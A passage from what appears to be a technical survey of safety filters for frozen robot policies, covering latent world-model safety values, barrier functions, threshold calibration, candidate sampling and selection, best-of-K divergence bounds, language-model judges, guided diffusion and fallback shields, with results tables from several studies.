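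$V$ cannot be computed exactly when the latent state has hundreds of dimensions, so it is approximated with reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each rollout starts from an encoded recorded observation, and a value network is fitted to the discounted equation with $\gamma = 0.9999$. A safety policy is trained at the same time to choose the action with the highest value. Because this training happens in the world model, the robot causes no further accidents, but the original recordings must contain some.

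At run time, the world model predicts the state one step ahead. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot executes the task policy's action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

The first test was a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter received only images and the car's heading, and learned from 2,000 trajectories of random driving. It classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a privileged version with access to the true state and dynamics. It misclassified unsafe states as safe in 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the privileged version. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible, and the privileged version did so from 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right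 turn could avoid the obstacle.

The second test compared the filter with a soft constraint and a constrained-MDP method. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure of 28 steps, the classifier reacted only at the end, when the blocks had fallen. The safety value turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. The task policy had trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, and each filter then supervised that same policy for 50 runs:

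| Method | Safe lift | Red block toppled | No lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Both filters used the same world model and classifier, so the comparison isolates the quantity that each critic learned. SQRL was very sensitive to its limit. Halving it prevented three more accidents but stopped most lifts. The latent filter was safer than SQRL with a limit of 0.1 by only four runs, and the results include only one threshold for the latent filter, so they don't show how sensitive it is to that threshold. The results also cover only one way of turning expected cost into a filter, not constrained MDPs in general.

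In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of lifting without a spill and 150 of lifting with a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy also trained a deliberately bad diffusion policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Once the seal was removed, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. A good policy spilled a single sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so there was no sign that the filter interfered needlessly.

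The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of them, it intervened too late. A likely reason is that the image encoder recognised the new bags while the world model mispredicted how they would move.

### Rules supplied at run time

A value function trained to avoid spilling sweets doesn't cover broken glass, so each new constraint normally requires new training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) avoids this by letting the user supply an image of the unwanted outcome, such as objects in a forbidden part of a table.

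The system encodes the image of the forbidden outcome as $z_c$ and measures its similarity to the current state. The margin is the negative of that similarity, and a state counts as a failure if the similarity is too high. Training picks a different recorded image as the forbidden outcome each time, so the network learns a value $V(z; z_c)$ for a range of constraints. Raw similarity between latent states works poorly because it also reflects irrelevant features. A small extra network, the projector, therefore learns to make two states similar only when the relevant objects are close together.

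In a simulated car task, Agrawal and colleagues tested their image-based filter on 50 constraint images. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states, was 0.942. Without the projector, it scored 0.755. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle scored 0.965 on that obstacle. On a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, the chocolates came closer to the forbidden region than allowed in under 2% of states. When the image showed a place between two regions covered by separate fixed filters, the image-based filter detected it but the fixed filters did not.

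The forbidden image has to resemble something in the world model's training data. The projector also needs measured object positions, which came from 300 labelled trajectories in the sweeping task. A user can therefore move a constraint easily but can't define an entirely new kind of harm with one photograph.

Language is a more flexible way to define what counts as unsafe. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a system that simulates the outcomes of ten action sequences and uses GPT-4o to judge, from one image of the start and two of the end, whether the robot achieved its current subtask. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) presents FOREWARN, which replaces the simulator with a learned world model and aligns that model's latent states with a vision-language model, so that the vision-language model can describe the predicted outcome in words.

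Either design could instead use a check for whether anything fell over. However, a check based on final images misses brief events, such as a contact force that exceeds Bolla's 200-newton limit halfway through and leaves no visible mark. A yes-or-no answer also gives no margin, so the builder can't make the filter slightly more cautious by moving a threshold.

### Smoother filters with barrier functions

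A threshold on the safety value leaves the task policy alone until the last moment and then overrides it completely. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the robot may use up its safety. In the version that Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, developed for latent states, an action passes if

$$Q(z,a) - \delta \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(V(z) - \delta\big)$$

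where $Q(z,a)$ is the safety value after action $a$, $\delta$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, a robot at a value of 1 may drop to 0.9, while a robot at 0.1 may drop only to 0.09. The filter samples many actions and executes the passing one closest to what the task policy proposed.

The safety filter needs a value that distinguishes between actions well before an accident. A classifier makes a poor margin function because its output jumps from "safe" to "failed" at the boundary and is nearly flat elsewhere, so all actions score about the same until it is almost too late to prevent an accident. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues add a penalty on the classifier's gradient between safe and failed examples, so that its output falls gradually. They use the same yes-or-no labels.

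They also prove a bound on how steep the value can be:

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}$$

$L_V$ and $L_\ell$ are the greatest slopes of the value and the margin, and $L_f$ is the largest factor by which one step can enlarge a small difference between states. The bound requires $\gamma L_f < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, this condition excludes almost any system in which small differences grow, such as a block about to topple. The bound also shows that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value, but not that it is necessary, so the evidence against steep margins comes from experiments.

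Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues also change the critic's training data. An ordinary safety critic is trained mostly on the safety policy's cautious actions, but at deployment it has to evaluate the task policy's actions. They therefore train it on equal shares of actions from both policies. In a test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, a version without this mixture behaved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

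In a simulated car task, the barrier filter changed the steering by 45% less than a switching filter with the same smoothed margin. That switching filter intervened more heavily than the one with the ordinary classifier, though, and against the latter the reduction is about 27%. The bag of sweets gave clearer results, with 60 trials per filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
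|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smoothed margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Switching prevented every spill but left the total number of safe lifts unchanged. The smoothed barrier filter added 25 safe lifts, 20 of them from one of the three starting positions. From another starting position, it still stalled in 60% of trials, sometimes because it had pushed the policy into situations the policy hadn't seen in training.

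A system that chooses among a policy's own samples can use the barrier condition in its selection rule instead of the fixed threshold. The smooth margin matters there too, because the system can't rank candidates that all get the same value.

### Setting the threshold

With a perfect value function, the right threshold would be zero. In practice, builders add a buffer for errors and delays. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy set the threshold at 0.4 for the blocks and 0.3 for the sweets. These values have no unit because a classifier's output is not a distance, so a threshold from one system can't be reused in another.

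A better way is to choose an acceptable rate of false accepts and set the threshold from held-out failures, for instance by conformal calibration. Two filters with the same rate can differ greatly in how many safe actions they refuse. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They calibrated two filters to pass about 12% of spills. The filter that used only camera images had to reject any motion with a predicted failure probability above 0.02, while the one that also had a touch sensor could use a threshold of 0.24. Both let through 14% of pours when the bottle was full. When it was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours and the other allowed 60%.

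Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this cost for a simulated ball in a maze with a movable block. The table gives the share of safe actions that each filter refused:

| Permitted false accepts | World model's own latent state | Latent state also trained on safety labels | Separate encoder trained only on safety labels |
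|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

At the 2% setting, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals with no filter, and 39%, 32% and 72% with the three filters. The filter using the separate encoder did best because that encoder kept the block's position. The world model's encoder received the same images but kept almost no information about the block, and its filter made the same decision wherever the block stood. These results come from one maze and one world model.

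An average acceptance rate can also hide a much higher rate for one kind of accident, so builders should calculate the rate for each kind separately. The filter on the world model's own latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those that the block caused.

### Errors in the labels

One person marked the first failed frame in each of the 1,300 bag recordings, and every later frame counted as failed. This took about two and a half hours. The shortcut works for spills because they are permanent, but a brief excess of force needs frame-by-frame labels.

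The labelling rule helps define what counts as safe. Kim and colleagues counted a spill only if more than five grains of rice fell out, so a filter trained on their labels treats four spilled grains as safe.

Errors in the margin spread through the Bellman equation. If the margin is too high by 0.1 in every state, the value is too high by exactly 0.1, and raising the threshold by the same amount corrects it. Isolated errors are harder to fix. A safe state marked as a failure also lowers the value of earlier states whose only way out leads through it, so the filter becomes too cautious. A failure marked as safe looks like an escape route, and because the equation takes the maximum over actions, the safety policy may steer towards it. An optimistic world model similarly makes the value overconfident and delays intervention, according to *When World Models Lie* (2026).

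Mootz and colleagues trained their networks on labels that recorded collisions in the braking phase after an action but missed those during the action itself. They set the filters' thresholds on corrected labels, and the filters still accepted only about 2% of hazards. Clean calibration data can therefore control the overall rate of false accepts even when the training labels are faulty. They didn't measure how many more safe actions the filters refused because of the faulty labels.

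Correct labels don't help if the robot's sensors can't reveal the hazard. Kim and colleagues had an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and used an infrared camera to label temperatures above 72°C as failures. A filter that used only ordinary images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A simple classifier on those images had 87% accuracy but only 63% balanced accuracy, because most frames were safe. When the world model was trained to predict infrared images, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with only the ordinary camera at deployment. It still couldn't determine the wax's temperature, so it often lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

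## Sampling candidate actions and choosing one

Even with a perfect safety condition, there is no safe action to choose if every candidate fails it, so the builder has to consider how many candidates to draw and how much they differ.

### How many candidates to draw

Suppose that each candidate is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ of them are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

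$$P(\text{at least one safe}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

Solving for $K$ gives the number of candidates needed:

| Chance that one candidate is safe | Candidates for a 95% chance of a safe one | Candidates for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

Real policies do worse than this. Samples drawn with separate random seeds are independent only for a given observation, and $p$ varies a lot between observations. If the policy mislocates a mug, nearly all of its chunks will reach for the wrong place.

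Suppose a policy produces safe chunks 90% of the time in half of the states it encounters and 10% of the time in the other half. Its average is 50%, so the formula gives a 97% chance that at least one of five candidates is safe. The true figure is 70%, because all five are often unsafe in the difficult states.

The gap is wider when the nominal action is unsafe, which is when the filter is needed. In this example, the robot then has a 90% probability of being in a difficult state, so the chance that at least one of the other four candidates is safe is only 41%, while the formula gives 94%. In Bolla's tests, when the nominal chunk was unsafe, none of the 64 candidates was safe at 43% to 44% of decisions. If each candidate had had a 5% chance of being safe at every such decision, all 64 would have been unsafe at only 4% of them.

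A builder should therefore estimate $p$ separately for each state. One way is to replay logged observations, draw many samples at each observation and count how often none is safe. If that happens often, drawing a few more samples will help little.

Task performance also levels off as more candidates are sampled. Qi and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The score is the overlap between block and target, with 1 for a perfect match, and the world model predicts the block's position directly. The policy alone scored 0.812. Choosing the best of 100 candidates raised this to 0.898, and the best of 1,000 to 0.932, but the best of 5,000 scored only 0.934. Planning with the exact simulator scored 0.952. Adding candidates also makes it more likely that the world model will score a bad one too highly.

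### Widening the choice

If 90 out of 100 samples take the same route around a mug, rolling out all of them wastes computation. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, FOREWARN draws 100 plans from a diffusion policy and merges similar ones, leaving six. Sampling takes little computation compared with judging each outcome, so the system has a good chance of finding a rare alternative with only modest computation.

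Merging can't add an action that the policy never produces. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds motion primitives, short fixed movements that don't come from the policy. The system draws five chunks from π0, a predecessor of π0.5, and adds eight primitives: one for each of six directions, one that opens the gripper and one that closes it. Each primitive lasts ten steps, like the policy's chunks.

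A latent world model predicts the outcome of each of the 13 candidates and decodes each prediction into images. A separate vision-language model estimates how much progress the robot makes towards completing the instruction between each predicted image and the next. A candidate's score is the sum of these estimates, and the robot executes the highest-scoring candidate. None of the models was trained on data from the test laboratory.

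The robot had to pick up four objects that were absent from the policy's training data and put each in a container. An earlier version of the paper by Cui and colleagues gives the number of successes in 20 trials per object:

| Candidates | Choice | Phone | Mustard | Tape | Eraser | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy sample | None | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 23.75% |
| Five policy samples | Highest score | 7 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 42.5% |
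| Eight primitives | Highest score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Five samples and eight primitives | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Five samples and eight primitives | Highest score | 12 | 11 | 16 | 14 | 66.25% |

The primitives account for more than half of the improvement, although they never complete the task on their own. The policy often left the gripper stuck above an unfamiliar object, and a simple movement could free it. The results with random choice show that the extra variety is harmful without a good way to rank the candidates.

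Cui and colleagues picked objects that the policy had handled badly in preliminary tests, so the gain may be smaller for ordinary objects. In a separate test with several objects on the table, the robot touched or tried to grasp the one named in the instruction in 56.25% of trials, compared with 38.75% for the policy alone. Raising the number of policy samples from three to five improved success on the eraser task, but using seven brought little further improvement.

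Cui and colleagues report that a steering step takes about 13 seconds, or one second per candidate, because the code evaluates the candidates one after another. They checked the world model by scoring real video clips and imagined versions of the same clips, and found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two sets of scores. Some imagined rollouts showed the robot picking up an object that it couldn't actually grasp. Cui and colleagues attribute this to training data in which most attempts succeed, the same explanation that Yang and colleagues give for optimism bias.

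DreamSteer has no safety condition. A builder who adds one should be especially careful with the primitives. A policy trained on demonstrations has some tendency to avoid a glass that the demonstrators avoided, but a primitive such as a fixed downward movement is the same whatever is below the gripper, so only the filter can prevent a collision.

### Rejecting unsafe candidates or penalising them

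The selection rule is a hard filter, with no exceptions for a high reward. A soft constraint would instead keep all the candidates and subtract a penalty from the reward $R_k$ in proportion to the shortfall below the threshold $\delta$:

$$\text{score}_k = R_k - \lambda \max\{0,\ \delta - m_k\}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much progress one unit of missing margin costs. Consider five invented candidates and a threshold of 0.10:

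| Candidate | Progress | Margin | Hard filter | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.02 | Rejected | **0.78** | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.03 | Rejected | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.12 | **Passes, chosen** | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | Passes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Passes | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The hard filter picks candidate 3. The penalty with weight 1 picks candidate 1, which is unsafe, because the penalty for its shortfall is only 0.12, less than the 0.2 of extra progress.

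Any weight above 1.67 corrects this decision, but the weight needed depends on which candidates the policy produces. Without candidate 3, the weight would have to exceed 5.7 for the system to choose a candidate that passes the threshold. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would also multiply the weight needed by ten.

A large enough weight rules out predicted violations when a passing candidate exists. If progress always lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 10 is enough. Every candidate with a negative margin falls short of the threshold by more than 0.10, so it loses more than 1 point and can't beat a candidate that passes. This works only because the threshold is above zero. With a threshold of zero, a candidate could fail by a tiny amount and lose almost nothing, whatever the weight.

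With a hard filter, small errors near the threshold can change the choice abruptly. If the world model underestimates candidate 3's margin by 0.03, the filter rejects that candidate and the robot executes candidate 4, which makes much less progress. A penalty also ranks the candidates when all of them fail, and gradient-based methods can use it to improve an action. For choosing between finished candidates, though, the hard filter is the better default because it rejects any candidate with a predicted violation, however much progress the model predicts.

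*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which analyses how a VLA can choose from a finite set of candidates, points out that a ranking depends only on differences between scores. The choice therefore stays the same if every predicted reward is too high by 0.2. An error shared by all the margins, however, can change which candidates pass the threshold. If every margin in the example is too high by 0.08, candidate 2 appears to have a margin of 0.11, passes the filter and is chosen.

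### How far selection moves the policy

Selection changes which actions the robot executes, and a large change could undermine skills that the builder wanted to keep. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between an action's probability with selection, $\pi_K$, and its probability under the original policy, $\pi$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_K}\left[\log \frac{\pi_K(a)}{\pi(a)}\right]$$

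With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero means no change.

Suppose that the system draws $K$ candidates and executes the one with the highest score. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible actions that score lower than a given action. For a single random sample, $u$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $K$, its density is $K u^{K-1}$, so high-scoring actions become more likely. The average of $\log u$ under this density is $-1/K$, which gives

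$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log K + (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

This calculation assumes that no two actions tie and that no single action has a noticeable probability. In general, the result is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Many papers on language models had treated it as exact. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which is better. However many samples the system draws, it can at most choose the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs, which include the action chunks of a diffusion policy.

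Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected output beats a fresh sample from the original model at most $K/(K+1)$ of the time, as judged by the same score:

| Candidates | Largest possible shift | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 nats | 83% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 99.9% |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 can add as much as 2.3 nats of shift, but it raises the highest possible win rate by less than one percentage point.

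A pure filter samples until a candidate passes and then executes it. If a share $p$ of the policy's actions pass, each of them becomes $1/p$ times as likely and the rest become impossible, so the divergence is exactly $-\log p$. This is 0.69 nats for a pass rate of 50% and 3.0 nats for a pass rate of 5%. A strict filter can therefore change the policy more than choosing the best of 16 does.

The best-of-$K$ bound still holds when selection uses both a filter and a reward, because together they produce a single ranking in which every passing candidate comes before every failing one. The bound no longer applies if the robot executes an action the policy didn't sample, such as a fallback or one of DreamSteer's primitives.

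The system can only execute an action that appears among the $K$ samples, so no action can become more than $K$ times as likely as it is under the policy alone. If the policy throws a cup once in 10,000 chunks, choosing from 16 candidates can raise this to at most 16 in 10,000, even if the world model always ranks the throw first.

These limits apply to one decision. The divergences add up over a task, so 20 decisions with 16 candidates each could shift the policy by as much as 37 nats. A filter that keeps the nominal action whenever that action passes will usually shift the policy much less. A small shift does not mean that the selected actions are safe, since the original policy may itself be dangerous.

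*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* describes a more direct way to stay close to the policy. The method ranks a candidate action only if the policy gives it a high enough likelihood and it passes safety and feasibility checks. This guards against strange actions that happen to score well, but it may also exclude the only safe action if that action is unusual.

### Ranking and refining by predicted reward

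Qi and colleagues' generative predictive control shows how much imagined rollouts can improve a frozen policy and how much computation they require. It has no safety condition, so its results measure only task performance.

The diffusion policy outputs 16 actions at a time. The world model, also a diffusion model, takes recent camera images and one action and generates the next image in three denoising steps. Repeating this for each action produces the imagined rollout. Qi and colleagues first trained the world model to predict single images and then trained it on whole sequences of its own predictions.

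A small network estimates the reward from the predicted images. When a task's reward is hard to define numerically, a vision-language model can instead choose among the candidates based on each candidate's last predicted image.

The simplest version, ranking, draws $K$ chunks and executes the one with the highest predicted reward. Another version, refinement, starts from one sampled chunk and improves it. It computes how the predicted reward would change with each number in the chunk, then moves the whole chunk a small step in the direction that increases the reward:

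$$a^{(i+1)} = a^{(i)} + \eta\, \nabla_{a} R\big(W(o_t, a^{(i)})\big)$$

Here $W$ is the world model, $R$ the reward network, $o_t$ the recent observations and $\eta$ the step size. Refinement can reach actions that the policy didn't sample. Its $M$ steps have to run one after another, whereas ranking can evaluate all its candidates in parallel. The system can also combine the two by refining each of $K$ samples and picking the best result.

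A diffusion world model normally starts each prediction from random noise, so the same action can lead to different predicted images. Qi and colleagues set this noise to zero at deployment, so predictions for two action chunks differ only because of the actions. Without this step, refinement failed because the gradients were too erratic.

Freezing the noise is less suitable for a safety test. If a mug might stand or fall after a push, a single prediction shows only one of these outcomes. A builder could instead roll out every candidate with the same few noise samples and keep each candidate's worst margin. This would still compare candidates fairly and would reveal some of the risk, but each extra noise sample requires another rollout per candidate.

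On the image-based version of the block-pushing task, the average scores over 100 runs and the times for one decision were:

| Method | Score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.642 | 0.46 s |
| Ranking, 50 candidates | 0.698 | 5.8 s |
| Ranking, 100 candidates | 0.739 | 11.7 s |
| Refinement, 1 candidate, 25 steps | 0.791 | 39.1 s |
| Both, 10 candidates, 25 steps each | 0.882 | 374 s |

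Ranking 100 candidates improved the score by about 0.1 and took 26 times as long as the policy alone. The combination improved it by 0.24 but took more than six minutes per decision. A refinement step took about 14 times as long as rolling out one more candidate for ranking.

Refining samples doesn't always work better than ranking them. When the world model predicted the block's position instead of images, refining one sample for 30 steps scored 0.886, slightly below the 0.898 for ranking 100 samples. Refining 30 samples for 20 steps each scored 0.891, so the extra computation barely helped.

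The policy's suggestions were essential. Three planners that searched for actions without them had success rates below 0.2 on the image-based task. Training the world model on random exploration as well as demonstrations improved performance by about 10% for both ranking and refinement.

In tests on a real robot, including folding clothes, ranking the candidates took about three seconds per decision. World model rollouts took up 90% to 95% of the running time, so speeding up the world model's image generation would save much more time than speeding up the policy.

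Ranking is a more cautious choice than refinement for a safety filter. A gradient step can turn a safe chunk into an unsafe one, so a builder who refines chunks has to apply any safety condition to the final chunk. Refinement also removes the limit on how much more likely an action can become, because the result need not be one of the policy's samples.

### A language model as the judge

FOREWARN's policy outputs plans of 64 actions. The six merged plans go to a Dreamer-type world model trained on 300 recordings per task, including failures. The system passes the predicted latent states through a small adapter into a language model with 11 billion parameters, without first turning them into images. The researchers fine-tuned the language model to describe each outcome in detail, for example that the robot grasps the cup by its handle. The same model then uses the six descriptions and the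 instruction to choose a plan.

*From Foresight to Forethought* reports results for three tasks on a real robot: serving a cup of water, picking up a bag of chips without crushing them and moving a fork into a bowl. After testing the original instructions, the researchers changed them. For the cup, the new instruction stated that the handle was covered in oil, so grasping the handle was now wrong and grasping the rim was right. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

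| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new instruction | Bag, new instruction | Fork, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Trained success classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Language model without a world model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The classifier used the same world model as FOREWARN and did as well on the original instructions, but it failed on the new ones because it had learned a fixed definition of success. A language model is therefore most useful when the requirements change. Otherwise, a simpler classifier may be enough.

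People judged the descriptions correct in 87% of cases for the cup and 75% for the bag. GPT-4o, which had no special training for this task, was right in 36% and 33% of cases when it looked at images decoded from the predictions. With real images of what happened, it was right in 61% and 43%, so the world model accounted for only part of its errors.

An error rate of one in four for the bag would be high for a safety test. FOREWARN also has the language model pick the best of the six plans, and even the best may not be acceptable. A safer design would test each plan against a separate safety condition and let the language model choose among those that pass.

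One decision takes 3.7 seconds, of which the world model takes 0.1 seconds, the descriptions 1.3 seconds and the final choice 2.3 seconds. In generative predictive control, by contrast, predicting images takes nearly all the time.

### Steering the sampling itself

All these methods except refinement are applied only after the policy has finished its chunks. A diffusion policy builds each chunk gradually, so a system can also influence the chunk during that process. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) does this with images of outcomes that the user wants or wants to avoid.

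A learned model takes the current image and the unfinished chunk and predicts features of the resulting scene. Let $\hat z$ be this prediction, and let $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ contain the features of the wanted and unwanted images. The guidance score is

$$d = \log \sum_{z \in Z^+} e^{-\lVert z - \hat z\rVert^2/\sigma} \;-\; \log \sum_{z \in Z^-} e^{-\lVert z - \hat z\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

It rises as the prediction gets closer to any of the wanted outcomes and falls as it approaches an unwanted one. The constant $\sigma$ controls how much the closest image dominates. At each denoising step, the system adjusts the policy's noise estimate $\varepsilon_\theta$ in the direction that raises the score:

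$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A^j, j) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_j}\;\nabla_{A^j} d$$

The factor $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_j}$ makes the adjustment larger while the chunk is still noisy, and $s$ sets the overall strength. Because the predictive model has to evaluate unfinished chunks, Du and Song added noise to half of the actions in its training data. Steering was much less effective without this added noise.

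On a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button, the guided robot performed the requested behaviour in 70% of runs on average, 8.7 times as often as with the unguided policy. In a test with a real robot and two cups, guidance led the robot to the cup of the requested colour in 72.5% of runs. The guided robot also reached a cup hidden behind another one in 80% of runs, although the policy alone usually took the nearer cup.

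Guidance is especially useful for rare behaviours. Du and Song removed 99% of the demonstrations of turning on the switch from the policy's training data. The guided policy still turned it on in 40% of runs, more often than a system that used the same predictive model to choose among finished samples. However, the comparison favours guidance because the selection system drew only five samples. A behaviour that makes up 5% of a policy's samples will be missing from 77% of sets of five. Selection from 100 samples would have been a stronger baseline.

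Guidance pushes a chunk away from unwanted outcomes but doesn't reject the chunk if the push is too weak, so it acts as a penalty rather than a hard filter. Increasing $s$ strengthens the push but can make the movement incoherent, because it takes the unfinished chunk into regions where the policy's noise estimates are unreliable. Du and Song reduce this problem by repeating each denoising step four times, which adds computation.

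Guidance also has no built-in limit on how far it can shift the policy. It needs access to every denoising step, so a team that can only send observations to a hosted policy and receive finished chunks can't use it. Du and Song's images show outcomes but not the path to them, so it's hard to use them to specify a rule such as keeping a carried cup upright.

A builder can combine the two approaches by drawing some candidates with guidance and some without, then rolling out all the finished chunks and applying the hard filter. Guidance makes it more likely that at least one candidate is safe, but a candidate must still pass the filter before the robot may execute it.

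## What to do when no candidate passes

In Bolla's tests, when the nominal chunk was unsafe, even 64 candidates often included no safe one. Selection can't help in such cases, but the robot still has to do something, and even holding still has consequences.

### Choosing the least bad candidate

When no candidate passes, executing the one with the highest predicted margin is reasonable only if that margin beats every available fallback's by more than the world model's usual error. The least unsafe candidate may still break a glass, and a simple retreat that the policy never sampled might have avoided that. The ranking is also less reliable here, because a world model trained mostly on successes has few accidents in its training data. Comparing the fallbacks takes little extra compute, since a stop or a fixed retreat is just one more action sequence to roll out.

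The answer also depends on how the system adds up harm over time. Suppose a robot is holding a cup at a tilt of 18 degrees, 3 degrees over the limit. It can keep the cup there, or it can straighten it by first passing through 25 and 20 degrees and then staying at 15. Over four steps, the first option exceeds the limit by a total of 12 degrees and the second by 15, so the system chooses the first. It makes the same choice at each later decision, and the cup never returns to a safe angle.

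When a predictive safety filter finds no safe plan, a common remedy is to relax the limits as little as possible, but this isn't guaranteed to lead back to safety. In 2021, Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a version that adds a heavy penalty for plans that end outside a known safe region and makes the limits slightly stricter at each predicted step. If the excess at the last step counts ten times, keeping the cup at 18 degrees scores 39 and straightening it still scores 15, so the robot straightens it. They prove that, if the model is accurate, their measure of violation shrinks from one decision to the next.

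### Which fallback suits which failure

| Fallback | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold position | A slow arm with an empty gripper | The situation gets worse without any movement |
| Scripted retreat, such as reversing the last second of motion | Near misses on a path that was clear a moment ago | The gripper holds something fragile, or an object has moved into the path |
| Safety policy trained in imagination | Hazards that need a skilled response, such as an open bag that starts to tip | The world model mispredicts the hazard |
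| Smallest change to the nominal action that restores safety | Actions that are nearly right, such as an approach that is slightly too fast | No safe action lies nearby |
| Request for human help | Situations that the robot can hold safely for minutes | The accident is seconds away |

Stopping is unsafe when the robot can cause harm without moving further. A tilted cup keeps pouring, a pan over a hotplate keeps heating, and a gripper that holds its position against an object may keep pressing on it. Some machines can't freeze at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole. Even when the cart and pole are motionless, a tiny disturbance topples the pole, so the fallback has to keep balancing it.

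The safety policy that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained in imagination made accidents less severe as well as less frequent. The deliberately bad policy often spilled about 85% of the bag of sweets on its own, but with the safety policy the worst run spilled 24% and every other run less than 5%. However, the safety policy and the filter rely on the same world model, so one prediction error can both delay the intervention and make the response wrong. It is therefore worth keeping a simpler fallback that works without the world model.

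### Shields computed before deployment

Control engineers and computer scientists have long worked on systems that always have a safe action available. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from a written safety rule and a simplified model of everything the environment might do. They treat the problem as a game against a hostile environment and compute every situation from which the system can keep to the rule whatever the environment does. The resulting shield permits only actions that lead to such situations.

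In one example, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

This design works with a frozen policy because the shield can sit after the policy and correct its output. If the policy supplies a ranked list of actions, the shield executes the first safe one. If every listed action is unsafe, the shield picks a safe action outside the list. The game analysis guarantees that such an action exists, as long as the real environment behaves only in ways the simplified model allows.

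Even the water tank produced a game with 602 states. Bastani points out that the computation needed for such analysis can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and that many methods handle only a few variables. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes much of the manual work by generating the model automatically, but its demonstrations use small grid worlds. A robot arm working among household objects has far too many states for this approach.

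### Checking for a backup as the robot runs

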